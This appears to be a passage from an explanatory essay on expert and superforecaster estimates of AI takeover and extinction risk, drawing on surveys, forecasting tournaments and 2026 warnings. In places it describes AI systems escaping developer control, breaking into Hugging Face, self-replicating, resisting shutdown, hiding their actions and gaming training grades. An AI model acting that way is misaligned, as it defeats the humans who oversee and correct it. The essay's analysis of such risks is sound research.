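Surveys since then have seldom asked about control separately from other dangers. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 272 experts judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk, but these risks included people deliberately using AI to design biological weapons. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of national security experts surveyed put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the 2026 incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the incidents would have influenced the answers.

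In a poll at a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The attendees were a selected group, so the poll is weak evidence of what other experts believe.

Opinion about what to do may have shifted more widely. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions and samples differ, and a person might want a slowdown to protect jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

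### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers may know the technology well and still be poor forecasters, so the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included superforecasters. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
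| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0% to 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5% to 10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups' intervals overlap, so the true ratio is very uncertain. The ratio was smaller for a catastrophe short of extinction, which the AI experts gave a 12% chance and the superforecasters about 2%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

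Some readers thought the participants hadn't debated AI for long enough, because AI was one topic among many. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation with a much more intensive project.

### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI. The people who recommended them included staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

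Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls with someone from the other side every two weeks. In these calls each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-run risk. The project, published in 2024, produced these medians:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
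|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

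The two sides barely converged, and the debate caused little of that movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

The sceptics and the concerned group also did not disagree about whether very capable AI would arrive this century. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four long-run disagreements that mattered: how long AI would take to go far beyond people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned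 group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

The last row of the table is the closest to a question about control. The typical sceptic expected AI to gain at least as much power over people as people have over other species, but four centuries later than the typical concerned participant did. Not everyone thought this would be bad. "Existential catastrophe" was defined much more narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or world output below $1 trillion. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous but powerless would not count, so the sceptics' 0.12% is not their estimate of the risk of losing control.

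The search for cruxes was also discouraging. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. To illustrate how informative the better questions were for individuals, they described a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1% and who thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. Her estimate rises to 3.4% if the sign appears and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't.

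The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The break-in at Hugging Face is partly such a demonstration, though it doesn't settle whether AI can spread by itself and resist shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their views have changed as they expected.

The size of the gap may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. So someone classed as a sceptic in this study can still want governments to do a great deal about AI.

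### Individual warnings in 2026

Christiano's recent change of mind is the most striking. In September he wrote that he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported. In November he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that models are learning to game the grading they get in training.

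His other remarks give some idea of what he meant by "high risk". He had put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%. A constant yearly risk of 5% would mean a 14% risk over three years, and a constant 10% would mean 27%. He may expect the yearly risk to rise as systems improve, which would make the total higher.

The warning carries extra weight because Christiano long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If a takeover requires such AI, he could not consistently have put the risk of a takeover by 2030 above 15% at the time. Much of the change in his view may therefore come from shorter timelines, and a reader who rejects those timelines has less reason to accept the three-year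 warning.

Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". He was supporting an Anthropic safety researcher who had put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he has "zero concerns" about extinction. Hinton and LeCun's disagreement shows that eminence in AI research is not enough to settle the question.

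Many less famous insiders are worried too. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatures show that concern is common among people who see unreleased models, but not how likely the signatories think the outcome is or how many of their colleagues disagree.

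### Scoring forecasts of something that has never happened

Weather forecasters can show that it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check forecasts of an AI takeover this way, because there are no past cases to compare them with. Most research on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A superforecaster's record is therefore weak evidence of her skill at estimating the risk of extinction by 2100.

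Waiting to see whether an AI takeover happens will reveal less about which forecasters to trust than people may expect. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover by the end of 2029 a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If no takeover happens, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 80% and the second 99.9%, a ratio of only 1.25. Someone who began by trusting them equally should then trust the second slightly more, by about 56% to 44%. A takeover would favour the first forecaster by 200 to 1, but the information would then be of little use, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

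Evidence about the steps that could lead to a loss of control arrives sooner, because evaluators can test whether systems copy themselves, resist shutdown or hide what they are doing. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

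Expert opinion still rules out both the claim that informed people don't take the danger seriously and the claim that they agree it is likely. But averaging 0.12% and 20% would not give a trustworthy probability, because the result would depend mainly on how many people the organisers had invited from each side.
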